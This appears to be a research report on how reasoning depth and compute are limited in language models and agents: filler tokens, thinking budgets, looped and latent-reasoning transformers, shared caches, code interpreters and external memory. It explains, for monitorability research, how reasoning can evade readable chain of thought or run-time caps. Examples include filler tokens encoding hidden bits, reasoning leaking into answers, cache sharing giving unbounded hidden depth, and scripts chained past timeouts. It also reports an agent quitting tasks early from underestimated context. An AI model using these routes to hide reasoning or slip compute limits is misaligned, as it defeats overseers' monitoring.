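The output maximum and the thinking budget are run-time settings, like a provider's own maximum request length. The output maximum limits everything the model writes in one reply, and the thinking budget limits only the chain of thought before the answer. The model could compute more tokens after reaching either limit, but the software ends the reply or the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer several levels of reasoning effort (Liu and Honavar, 2026, *Thinking Leakage*). An effort level alone is a weaker control than a maximum, because the number of tokens the model produces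 depends on how the developer trained it to respond to that level.

A model that can only write text cannot raise any of these limits, though it can always use less by writing the token that ends its reply. The harness can replace old text with a summary when the window is nearly full and let the model continue. The window then still limits how much the model can look at in one pass, but no longer limits how long it can work.

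### Filler tokens

Written tokens lengthen the chain only if their content depends on what the model has computed. If a model writes a hundred dots before its answer, its layers can do useful work at each dot. But the token that enters the next pass is another dot, so no result gets from layer 60 back to layer 1. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a forum post, compares filler to making a model's layers larger and chain of thought to adding layers.

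A transformer with filler tokens can still solve only problems in TC0, but Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that with enough filler it can solve all of them. Their method uses n^k blank tokens, one for each way of choosing k positions from a text of n tokens, and checks all the choices at once. London and Kanade instead assign a token to each gate and each wire of a circuit, and use two layers of the transformer for each layer of the circuit. In both methods, the added tokens count toward the token limit. Checking every triple in a list of 50 items takes 125,000 blanks, which nearly fills a window of 131,072 tokens.

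Learning to use filler was difficult at first. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, gave a four-layer model lists of short digit strings and asked whether any three added up to zero, ignoring carries. The model learned to answer perfectly with dots as filler, but failed without them even after five times as much training. It learned to use the dots only from examples that split the work into independent sums. Examples of ordinary reasoning, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, were not enough. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

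Larger models do gain from filler, without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations, such as "a = 51, b = 2a − 21, what is 3b − 79?" Filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%, and raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, another open-weight model, from 18% to 36%. These problems look serial, since b depends on a and the answer depends on b, so the result seems to contradict the theory.

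One explanation, from a reply to the forum post, is that extra width may let a model finish a step in fewer layers, so that more steps fit into the same stack. Brauer and colleagues found results consistent with this when they decoded the intermediate values at each layer and position. With filler, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as in a single pass without filler, but were spread out over the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

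They also copied the stored activations at the dots from one problem into another. This moved the first problem's answer from rank 236 to rank 15 among the model's candidates for the second, so the dots carry information that the model uses. But the model gave that answer in only about 6% of cases, so the dots carry only part of what it needs to produce the answer.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but is more cautious about the cause. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when the filler had no access to the earlier text. The model could not have used the filler to work on the question, so the gain may have come from changes in position or in how the model spread its attention. Using lists of animals or fruits as filler reduced one model's multiplication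 accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, and the drop coincided with long outputs that ignored the answer format.

A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of hidden computation, and Brauer and colleagues' copying experiment is much stronger evidence, at least for the tasks they tested. Baherwani and colleagues found that, with filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition while keeping its accuracy on its main task. None of these experiments shows a chain with more dependent steps than the model has layers.

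That guarantee depends on the filler being fixed. If a model chose between a dot and a comma according to its latest result, each choice would carry one bit back to layer 1. The string would look like filler but work as a chain of thought, adding serial depth in a form that people could not read.

### Acting on an estimate of the limit

A model cannot raise its token limit, but it can change how it works as the limit approaches. To do this, it has to estimate how many tokens it has left. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave an early account of this in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition's engineers had seen that tracked its own context window.

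The model summarized its progress and hurried to finish when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room, because its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

Instructions at the start of the prompt did not fix this, so Cognition's engineers put reminders at both the beginning and the end. They got better results by switching on a test version of the model with a million-token window and using only the first 200,000 tokens. The model went back to working normally, as if it had plenty of room.

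The real limit was still 200,000 tokens. The engineers had changed only the apparent limit, and the model behaved accordingly. An operator who relies on a model to pace itself therefore depends on the model's estimate of how many tokens it has left. If the estimate is too low, the model stops too early, and if it is too high, the model may be cut off mid-task. Training a model to keep to a stated budget would not remove this problem unless the model also got an accurate token count.

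The model also saved notes to files without prompting, and did so more often as its context window filled. But the notes left out important details, and Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on them instead of its own system for summarizing old text. Sometimes the agent used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

This is one company's description of one model from September 2025, and it includes no measurements of how often the model stopped early or how much the trick helped. Still, it is hard to explain why the trick helped unless the model was responding to the apparent size of its window.

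### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A thinking budget covers only the tokens in the reasoning block. The model also feeds answer tokens back in at layer 1, so they add serial depth the same way reasoning tokens do. Turning the reasoning block off therefore restricts a model to one forward pass only if the answer is a single token.

Several papers have found models doing this. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model whose reasoning can be switched on or off, on problems from a mathematics competition. With reasoning off, the model left the reasoning block empty but still reasoned in its answer, writing phrases such as "wait" as it would when checking its work. It averaged 4,062 tokens per reply and solved 24% of the problems, compared with 11,394 tokens and 63% with reasoning on.

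Further training can make the switch less effective. Liu and Honavar studied three small models that had been trained with reasoning off. They measured the average difference between each model's internal activations with reasoning on and with it off. Adding this difference to the original model's activations, without changing any weights, reproduced most of the improvement from training. In the nine cases where training had moved the model toward its reasoning mode, removing that shift eliminated between 42% and 79% of the improvement. Much of the apparent improvement in direct answering was therefore reasoning that the model could already do, now written in the answer.

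Removing the shift also made the models repeat themselves more, which could lower accuracy for an unrelated reason. However, shifts in a random direction had almost no effect. Two models that training had moved away from the reasoning mode improved when Liu and Honavar undid the change. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and found that the boundary between the modes can move even when training uses only one of them.

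Training rewards correct answers, and models produce more of them when they reason in the answer. Tokens in the answer do not count toward the thinking budget, so this reasoning has the same effect on the limit as a deliberate attempt to get around it, though these experiments give no evidence of such an attempt.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tries to prevent this by separating the two modes in the model's architecture, on the theory that shared weights cause the leakage. With reasoning off, its answers were shorter and more accurate than those of comparable models, and contained far less reasoning. An operator who cannot redesign the model can instead cap the length of the whole reply. In Liu and Honavar's strongest test, one model's accuracy fell by four percentage points even though its answers contained more reasoning, apparently because the longer answers reached the overall token limit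 more often.

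## Looped and latent-reasoning models, where depth becomes a setting

An ordinary transformer can pass a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing a token. A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it picks a token. The operator can therefore deepen the computation behind each token by raising the number of passes, without adding weights or making the model write more.

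### The parts of Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that they trained on about 800 billion tokens. Huginn has only eight layers. Two layers, the prelude, turn the text into internal vectors. Four layers, the core, run over and over. The final two, the coda, turn the result into probabilities for the next token. For r loops:

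- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random noise
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r
- p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the text; P, R and C are the prelude, core and coda; s is the state that the loop updates; and p is the list of probabilities. The core receives e again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in small steps and needs the data at each step. Starting s from noise makes the model more likely to reach the same result from any starting point.

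A model trained with only 32 loops might fail at 10 or 60, so they drew a new loop count for each small batch of training text. They took a value from a bell curve with mean log 32 − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, then raised the mathematical constant e to that power. They used the result as the average of a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of random events, then drew a count from it and added 1. The loop count averaged 33, but most batches got fewer, and roughly one in twenty got 64 or more.

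The loop count is only worth changing if the model has learned to use the loops. In one of two failed training runs, the model predicted text no better after 32 loops than after one, because the core had learned to ignore the state from the previous loop. Adding loops to that model would only have used more electricity. A different arrangement of the normalization steps and a lower learning rate fixed the problem.

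### What more loops gained

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the finished model solved none with one loop and 42% with 32 loops. It wrote out its reasoning in this test, so the loops supplemented the written steps rather than replacing them.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the core only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, it solved 2% of the problems, while the looped model solved 10% with 32 loops. The two models had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but the looped model used more computation. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 2 billion, so running 32 loops takes about as much arithmetic as running an ordinary model with 2 + 32 × 1.5 = 50 billion parameters. The comparison therefore doesn't show that looping beats an ordinary model that takes the same amount of computation to run.

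How many loops help depends on the task. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, about 20 with one, and 32 with 25 to 50. When the model had to add several two-digit or three-digit numbers, it began to get answers right consistently only above 16 loops. Extra loops seem to help most when the model has more material to combine.

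There is little evidence that Huginn improves beyond 32 loops. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 5.69 with 64 loops and 5.66 with 32, a difference well within the standard error of about 0.4. Its best GSM8K score, 47%, came with 64 loops, but from a copy of the model with averaged weights, so the averaging may account for the improvement.

### One loop times the number of loops

Sheffield and colleagues calculate the opaque serial depth of a looped transformer (the longest chain of computation without a readable step) as the depth of one loop times the number of loops. In Huginn, the prelude and coda add a small fixed amount. Applying their formula for standard layers to Huginn's published dimensions gives these rough estimates for a text of 4,096 tokens:

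| Loops | Layers a token passes through | Opaque serial depth | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 650 | 7 billion |
| 32 | 132 | 10,700 | 100 billion |
| 64 | 260 | 21,100 | 196 billion |

At 64 loops, this small university model would be deeper than any open-weight model that reasons in text, none of which exceeds a depth of 17,000 by the same measure. Sheffield and colleagues note that even doubling depth through looping equals years of growth in ordinary models.

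In theory, a fixed number of loops adds nothing fundamental, because the model stays in TC0. But Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of loops grows as about log n, where n is the length of the text, a transformer can recognize every regular language and tell whether a route connects two points in a network. Under standard conjectures, no constant-depth transformer can do either.

Looping suits problems like the trail of 3,000 files because every round of the doubling method is the same operation on new data, so the same few layers can do all twelve rounds. A text eight times as long needs only about three more loops. By contrast, the corresponding chain-of-thought proof for regular languages uses about n written tokens for a text of length n.

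Merrill and Sabharwal's work on padding extends this by showing that, with enough blank tokens, a transformer that loops (log n)^d times can solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of depth (log n)^d can solve. These are still problems that can be split into parts and solved largely in parallel. Repeated squaring apparently can't be split this way, so the loop count has to grow in proportion to the number of squarings.

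*LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a paper on looped coding models, reports that the time per token grows with the number of loops, because each extra loop is another full pass through the shared layers. Memory grows too, because the software normally stores separate attention data for each layer on each loop. At 16 bits per number, Huginn with 32 loops needs about 2.8 megabytes per token for this data, or 11 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens, which is more than the 7 gigabytes its weights take up.

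### Reasoning without words

A looped transformer still outputs a token when its loops end. Continuous latent reasoning removes that step. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's final hidden state directly back into its first layer as the next input. The hidden state carries far more information than a token can.

By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, the depth of a reply is the depth of one pass times the number of hidden steps. Written reasoning of a thousand tokens contains a chain as long as a thousand hidden steps, but people can read it at every token. The limit on hidden steps is a run-time setting, like a thinking budget, and it controls both how much reasoning the model does and how much goes unread.

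Reasoning in discrete tokens can also be unreadable. Abstract chain of thought trains a model to reason in new tokens that have no assigned meaning in any human language. Each token carries only a few bits, like a word, but Sheffield and colleagues still multiply the depth by the number of steps.

Some models that look recurrent gain much less depth. Mamba passes a hidden state from each token to the next and usually runs one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel, with a depth that grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens. Since depth means the shortest chain of sequential steps that gives the same result, Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

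Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model that reads from a memory people cannot interpret, computes further, and writes the result back. The computation behind a stored item can keep growing across requests, so the number of layers, the text length and the width no longer bound its depth. An agent with such a memory could carry a hidden chain of computation through weeks of work, even with a strict limit on loops per token.

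### DiffusionGemma and what counts as readable

Calculating a model's depth requires deciding which points in its computation people can read. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found that this decision changes the result by a factor of about 26 for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, where they work. The model fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises the whole canvas up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another.

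Between revisions, the model passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. The vector is an average of the model's internal codes for all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "paid" a probability of 70% and "owed" 30%, the current token may be "paid", but the vector combines the codes for both words.

The ordinary model with the same basic design, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has a depth of at most 21,235 according to Google DeepMind's automatic calculator. DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times as great, if the vectors are unreadable, because all 48 revisions then form one opaque stretch. It drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's, if they are readable and only one revision counts. The higher number is a worst case, since the software usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, once the predictions are confident and stable, which cuts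 the depth to about a third.

To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors to a few tokens per position. The restricted model matched the full model on tests of coding, mathematics and science, whether they kept only the eight most likely tokens or only those with a probability above 3%. They then examined the retained tokens on 800 chat prompts. With the 3% cutoff, most were the final token at that position, a similar word, or a token that ended up at a nearby position. Many were arbitrary when eight tokens were kept per position, because the model was often almost certain of its first choice.

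This is good evidence for the lower figure, at least for this model. But the reasoning can be hard to follow even when each intermediate state is readable. Each revision contains up to 2,048 tokens (eight at each of 256 positions), all of which can change in the next one, and later words can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and warn that heavy training on outcomes alone could make a future model's vectors harder to interpret. In their tests, though, monitors got about as much useful information from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's.

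Sheffield and colleagues still classify the design as deep. Their measure depends on how developers built and trained the model, so a later experiment on the finished model can't lower its score. They also doubt that decoding hidden states will work as well on larger models.

### Who decides when to stop

In Huginn, whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops. The model does not receive that number as an input and cannot change it.

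Geiping and colleagues also tried an automatic stopping rule. After each loop, the software compares the probabilities for the next token with those from the previous loop, and it stops looping if they differ by less than a threshold (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0005). Questions on moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than questions on high-school mathematics, and the rule made no significant difference to conversation scores. The operator still sets the threshold and the maximum number of loops, but the number used for each token now depends on the model's computation.

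Other designs train part of the network to make this decision. In 2016, Alex Graves proposed adaptive computation time for recurrent networks. After each step, a small unit computes a halting value between 0 and 1 from the network's state. The network stops when the sum of these values reaches a threshold just below 1. If the values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it stops after the third step. It then averages the three steps' outputs with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, reducing the last weight so that they sum to 1. Training adds a penalty for every extra step, and the designer sets its size. The network therefore learns to balance the penalty for another step against the errors that step would prevent.

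Mixture-of-Recursions, a design from 2025, uses a small router instead. In one version, the router decides at the start whether each token gets one, two or three passes. In another, it ranks the tokens before each pass and sends only the top-ranked share through. The designer fixes the size of that share, so one token can get an extra pass only if another doesn't.

A learned halting rule lets a model vary how many loops it runs up to a maximum, but not raise that maximum. If the software stops every token at 32 loops, no halting value can produce a 33rd. The ranked version of Mixture-of-Recursions restricts the model further, since the model can change which tokens get the computation but not the total amount.

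Where there is no maximum number of loops, only the training penalty limits how many the model runs. This is a weak safeguard because it influences the model's behavior but doesn't enforce a limit at run time. Further training that rewards correct answers without penalizing loops would probably teach the model to run more loops before stopping, much as models learned to move their reasoning into the answer when only the reasoning block had a budget.

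An agent might also influence its loop count through what it writes. The halting unit reads internal states that depend on the text, much of which the agent wrote itself. In principle, the agent could get more loops per token by writing passages that make its state slow to settle. Whether any trained model does this is an open question.

Variable loops also make a token budget a poor measure of computation. In Huginn, a token that takes 4 loops needs about 16 billion operations and one that takes 64 needs 196 billion, but each counts as one token. A model can therefore use more computation within the same token budget without tampering with the token counter. A timeout or a meter on GPU time would register the difference.

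A learned exit rule does not always control how much computation a model does. Ouro-Thinking, a looped model from ByteDance, has a learned exit gate, but its public code appears to run all four loops every time and use the gate only to choose which loop's output to keep.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Loop counts became a matter of public dispute in September 2026. About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", which makes it a looped transformer. The site also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune) reported that some experts saw the use of recurrent depth as a dangerous step toward models with opaque reasoning.

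*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presented the news as the arrival of "neuralese recurrence", a hypothetical technology from the scenario *AI 2027*. Neuralese is reasoning in a model's own internal vectors, and recurrence means feeding those vectors back into the model without turning them into words. The essay then discussed whether the technology in the news was really the same thing. One important difference is that a basic looped transformer repeats its layers for one token and then has to write that token before it continues.

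OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. In response to The Information's report, Pachocki said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, without confirming or denying looping. A 60-layer stack that runs twice is as deep as a 120-layer stack that runs once. Pachocki also said that the ability to monitor models through their chain of thought was fragile and getting worse, for reasons independent of changes in architecture.

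*Caution*, an opinion column in Mint, quoted OpenAI's statement that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. The column linked this to recurrent depth and accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of starting a more dangerous race. OpenAI's statement does not support that link. The decline came with shorter and less informative written reasoning, and a more capable model might write less simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

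Sheffield and colleagues are more cautious. They say the cause is unclear, but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth playing a significant part. They also point out that GPT-4 may be a generous baseline, because OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit Pachocki's statement.

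Much of the concern was about later models and settings. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops but be running it with few. Competitive pressure could then lead the company to increase the number of loops without building a new model. Developers of ordinary models can't add depth this way, because a deeper model has to be trained first.

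The option's appeal depends on whether more loops help, and the evidence is mixed. Huginn's performance on mathematics improved steeply up to 32 loops, but it's a small model with few layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B is an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice, and its developers found that a third loop brought only small gains while making training slower and less stable. In a large model, dozens of loops may not help enough to justify the extra compute. If OpenAI has tested this on Astra, it hasn't published the results.

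### How a shared cache can remove the limit

One way of saving memory can break the usual guarantee that a looped transformer's loop count bounds the computation before each readable token. While generating text, a transformer caches numbers from earlier tokens for later tokens to read through attention. Normally, a token on its first loop can read only what earlier tokens computed on their first loop.

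Geiping and colleagues tried giving each token a fixed number of cache slots and reusing them. With 16 slots, the 17th loop overwrites the entry from the first, and so on. If the model runs 32 loops per token, the first loop for the next token reads from slot 1, which holds the previous token's result from loop 17. Information has then moved from a late loop to an early one without being written out as text.

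The new token can build on that result for another 16 loops and leave the new result for the next token. Each token adds 16 loops to the longest chain, so after 1,000 tokens the chain is about 16,000 loops long, although no single token has gone through more than 32. The written tokens could be meaningless filler while the reasoning went through the cache. Sheffield and colleagues agree that this variant would make depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

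Sharing the cache this way caused no measurable loss in Huginn's performance and required no further training. With only four slots, its conversation score was 5.86, compared with 5.66 without sharing, a difference well within the margin of error. Nanbeige's developers tried a similar saving and got worse results, so they released their model with separate caches.

Geiping and colleagues describe another change with a similar effect. The software can start each new token from the final state of the previous token instead of from random noise. This saved one or two loops per token and again needed no extra training. It also passes an unreadable state along the whole reply, as COCONUT does. With both changes, a few lines of the software that runs the model determine whether the depth has a limit, while the loop count stays the same.

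It is unclear from Pachocki's statement whether Astra does anything like this. He did not say whether he meant the depth behind one token or a whole reply. OpenAI has not described the model's cache, and nothing public shows that Astra shares it between loops. One commenter argued that OpenAI's assurances would be close to lies if it did.

### LatentMathBench

The person who raised the cache argument about Astra also built LatentMathBench, a test for signs of long hidden computation. Each problem gives a few variables small starting values, then changes them in a long series of steps, such as "b = b − d" and "c = d − b". The model has to reply with only the final value of one variable. The author checked that the models used no reasoning tokens.

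The score is the number of steps at which a model still solves half the problems. Astra's score was roughly four times that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times that of GPT-4. The author found this surprising for a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4, but said it proved nothing by itself.

The author then found that Astra could apparently predict the results of some long single-variable problems from statistical patterns, without doing every step. Multiplication and division cause this flaw by making some results more likely than others, so the author built two new versions. One only swaps values, and the other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still beat the others by a factor of about three. One person replied that the jump was striking but doubted the explanation, because OpenAI's statements seemed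 to rule out recurrence.

The test is also a poor way to detect a shared cache. Software usually processes a whole prompt in parallel, with every token on the same loop. An early loop then can't read a later loop's results, because no token has reached the later loop yet. The extra depth would appear when the model generates tokens one by one, and in this test it generates only a short answer. Unless OpenAI processes prompts in an unusual way, a shared cache would not explain Astra's score.

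A threefold gain also doesn't require three times the depth. A model can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, as in the doubling method for the trail of files. If it does, one more round doubles the number of steps it can handle, and two more quadruple it. Better training could teach a model to do this within the layers it already has. The benchmark's author drew the narrower conclusion that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing it down.

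## A model with a code interpreter and external memory

A model that can run code can write a short program for a long computation and leave the work to a processor. For steps that a program can carry out, the number of layers then no longer limits how many the agent can complete, and the limit becomes environmental instead of architectural.

### A million updates

The task is to find the millionth result of a repeated calculation that starts from 5. Each step squares the current number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by p, a fixed 27-digit prime. The first results are 26, 677, 458,330 and 210,066,388,901. The squares soon exceed p, and from then on the results look like random numbers of up to 27 digits.

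This is the earlier squaring problem with a larger divisor and an added 1, which rule out easy ways to skip ahead. With a divisor of 989, the results would have to start repeating within 989 steps, but with a 27-digit prime they should run for trillions of steps before repeating. Adding 1 matters because plain squaring has a shortcut for anyone who knows the divisor's factors. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for squaring and adding 1, or proved that none exists.

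If each update takes six layers, an optimistic assumption for numbers this long, a 60-layer model can do about ten updates in one forward pass. A million updates would take six million layers. The circuit measure leads to the same conclusion with fewer assumptions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 11,662 sequential operations for Gemma 3 27B, so even if each operation did a complete update, one pass would cover about 1% of the task.

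If the model writes out every result, each one takes nine tokens at three digits per token, plus one token to separate it from the next. The whole job takes ten million tokens. Several limits now apply, one after another:

- The invoice company's maximum of 4,000 tokens per reply is reached after 400 results.
- Without that maximum, a context window of 131,072 tokens fills up after about 13,000 results. The harness can get past this by deleting old results, because each update needs only the latest one.
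- At a price of $10 per million tokens, the job costs $100, and the company's budget is two dollars. At 100 tokens per second, it takes almost 28 hours.

Errors would probably ruin the job before the money ran out. The model would need an error rate of at most about seven in ten million per update to have an even chance of getting all one million updates right.

The third route is a program of about 60 tokens, including a line that sets p:

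```
x = 5
for i in range(1_000_000):
    x = (x * x + 1) % p
print(x)
```

An ordinary laptop runs this in under a second. The chain of dependent updates is as long as before, but each update takes far less computation. Even if the interpreter uses a thousand machine instructions per update, the total is a billion, about a hundredth of the arithmetic the 60-layer model does to write a single token.

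| Route | Updates in sequence | Tokens written | Limit that binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | About 10 | 1 | Number of layers |
| Written steps | 1,000,000, if nothing stops the model | 10 million | Reply maximum, then context window, then money and time |
| Short program | 1,000,000 | About 60 | Sixty-second timeout on scripts |

Changing the million to a billion would add at most a token or two to the program, but the program would then run for a few minutes and hit the timeout. For this task, the interpreter has replaced an architectural limit with an environmental cap.

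The agent can also get a lot of work done within that cap without editing the timeout or falsifying a count. A script can stop after fifty seconds and save the current value of x to a file, and the next script can continue from there. The timeout applies to each script separately, so the total depends on how many scripts the harness allows. To limit the total, an operator has to cap processor time across the whole run.

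### Universality with external memory

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) asked whether external memory would let an existing language model carry out any possible computation. A deterministic model that reads at most 4,096 tokens has a finite number of possible inputs, so on its own it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. There are many problems that no such machine can solve.

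A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine, and so run any algorithm, if its tape starts with a suitable description of that machine. Schuurmans chose a very small one, called U15,2, which has 15 states and a tape of 0s and 1s. For each state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves right and enters state B. If it reads a 1, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in A.

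The language model was Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and Schuurmans did not change its weights. The memory was a dictionary that stores values under names. It held the symbol in each tape cell, the current position on the tape, and one prompt for each of the 15 states. A special entry named "op" held the prompt for the next step. The system repeats one cycle:

1. The software fetches the prompt from "op" and inserts the symbol from the current tape cell.
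2. The model reads the prompt, which contains an if-then rule, and writes the string that the rule calls for.
3. The software finds the instructions in that string and updates the tape cell, the position and "op".
4. If "op" now contains the word "halt", the system stops.

The result would be worthless if the software around the model did the real computing, so Schuurmans restricted that software to simple pattern matching and to adding or subtracting 1, which a finite automaton can do. The Turing machine has 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state follows the same rule for both symbols, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried them all, and the model gave the right string each time. If the model always answers the same prompt the same way, every cycle matches one step of the Turing machine, however long the run.

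The argument assumes unlimited memory and a position counter that can grow without limit. It also assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token (temperature zero) and gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. A person wrote the prompts, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could program the machine itself.

The model in this computer only chooses between two strings, which a lookup table with 29 rows could also do. Most of the computer's power comes from its unlimited memory, since a suitable finite controller with an unlimited tape is a universal machine. The experiment provided evidence that a model trained on text could serve as that controller without further training.

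A universal machine can be arbitrarily slow, because universality concerns only what it can eventually compute. By the rule of two operations per parameter, Flan-U-PaLM does about a trillion operations per token. If a prompt and its answer total 1,000 tokens, moving one cell along the tape takes about a quadrillion operations. At one second per call, a million machine steps would take more than eleven days. The million updates would take far longer, because the machine would have to square 27-digit numbers one binary symbol at a time.

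Universality is also compatible with poor reliability, because the proof covers only 29 exact prompts. Schuurmans described the model's behaviour as "brittle", and some other models failed the test. Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably follow rules of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so the prompts use only "if" and "then". An even smaller universal machine, with six states and four symbols, needed three such rules in a row for each state, and Schuurmans could get it to work only by adding extra states with one rule each. Current models handle conditionals much better, but a system that makes one mistake in a million steps is still universal only in theory.

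A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), proves that an unaided language model, with no external memory, can simulate a universal Turing machine if its chain of thought can grow without limit. The text itself serves as the memory, arranged as a circular queue. In principle, then, an interpreter doesn't extend the range of problems that a model with unlimited text can solve, but it lets the model solve some of them with far fewer tokens. The million updates, for example, take 60 tokens instead of ten million.

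### Computation, memory and more model calls

A code interpreter can give an agent ordinary computation, memory outside the context window, and a way to call other language models. Most agents get all three through the same interpreter, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) separated the effect of the model calls from that of the other two.

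The system stores the user's text in a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's context. At first, the model sees only basic facts about the text, such as its length, a short opening passage and how to read more. It writes code to search or split the text, sees a shortened version of the output, and writes more code. It then stores its answer in a variable named "Final". In one version the model had only the code and the stored text, while in another its code could also send pieces of the text to a language model.

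The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, whose context window holds 272,000 tokens. The extra calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Test | Length of text in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With code and stored text | With calls to GPT-5-mini as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (questions about 1,000 documents) | 6–11 million | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| CodeQA (questions about large programs) | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
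| OOLONG (classifying and counting lines) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (comparing pairs of entries) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the code interpreter and external memory account for nearly all of the improvement. The text is far too long for the model's context window, but each answer depends on only a few documents, which a program can search for.

OOLONG is different because the model has to judge the meaning of almost every line, which ordinary Python code can't do. With code alone, GPT-5 did worse than with no tools. Zhang and colleagues examined runs with another model, Qwen3-Coder, and found that it fell back on matching keywords when it had no model to call. OOLONG-Pairs fits easily into GPT-5's context window, so the window's length can't explain the score of 0.1. The task is hard because the number of comparisons grows with the square of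 the number of entries. These two tests have only 50 and 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The number of calls also depends on how the model makes them. A loop of a few lines of code can start a thousand calls, while a model that has to write out every request can make only as many as fit in its replies. The context window still limits the main model, because every turn adds text to it. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5 gets 136 turns, but it can start thousands of calls in any one of them.

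Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, worked out how much such calls add in theory. In their model, a call opens a new context for part of the problem. When that part is done, only its answer goes back to the context that made the call. The power of the system depends on how deeply calls can nest, where S is the number of tokens in the largest context and is at least as large as the input:

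- With no calls, the model can solve any problem that takes about S steps, and none that takes much more than S² steps.
- If calls can nest only to a fixed depth, it can solve any problem that needs about S units of memory, however many steps that takes. A single context with regular summaries is equally powerful.
- If calls can nest without limit, it can solve any problem whose number of steps is at most exponential in S.

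The million updates need very little memory, so summaries or shallow calls are enough. Deep nesting helps with problems whose working memory wouldn't fit in any one context. One of the proofs breaks a long computation into small questions, such as what was in tape cell 40 after step 900,000. A new context handles each question by calling another context about the step before, and so on back to the start. Each context needs to hold only the input, the step number and the cell number, and a step number up to a million fits in 20 binary digits.

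Yang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated calls can inflate the total number of tokens and that their basic model doesn't include saving answers. If each question leads to two more about the previous step, and the system doesn't save the answers, the number of calls doubles with every step back. Calls also don't shorten the input if a context has to read all of it. Zhang and colleagues' system avoids this by leaving the text in a variable.

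Costs vary widely between runs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the typical run was cheaper than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but the average run cost more because a few runs went poorly and made a great many calls. On OOLONG, when the called models could make calls of their own, the average cost was $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25. A two-dollar budget would have stopped some of those runs, making money the binding limit rather than the context window.

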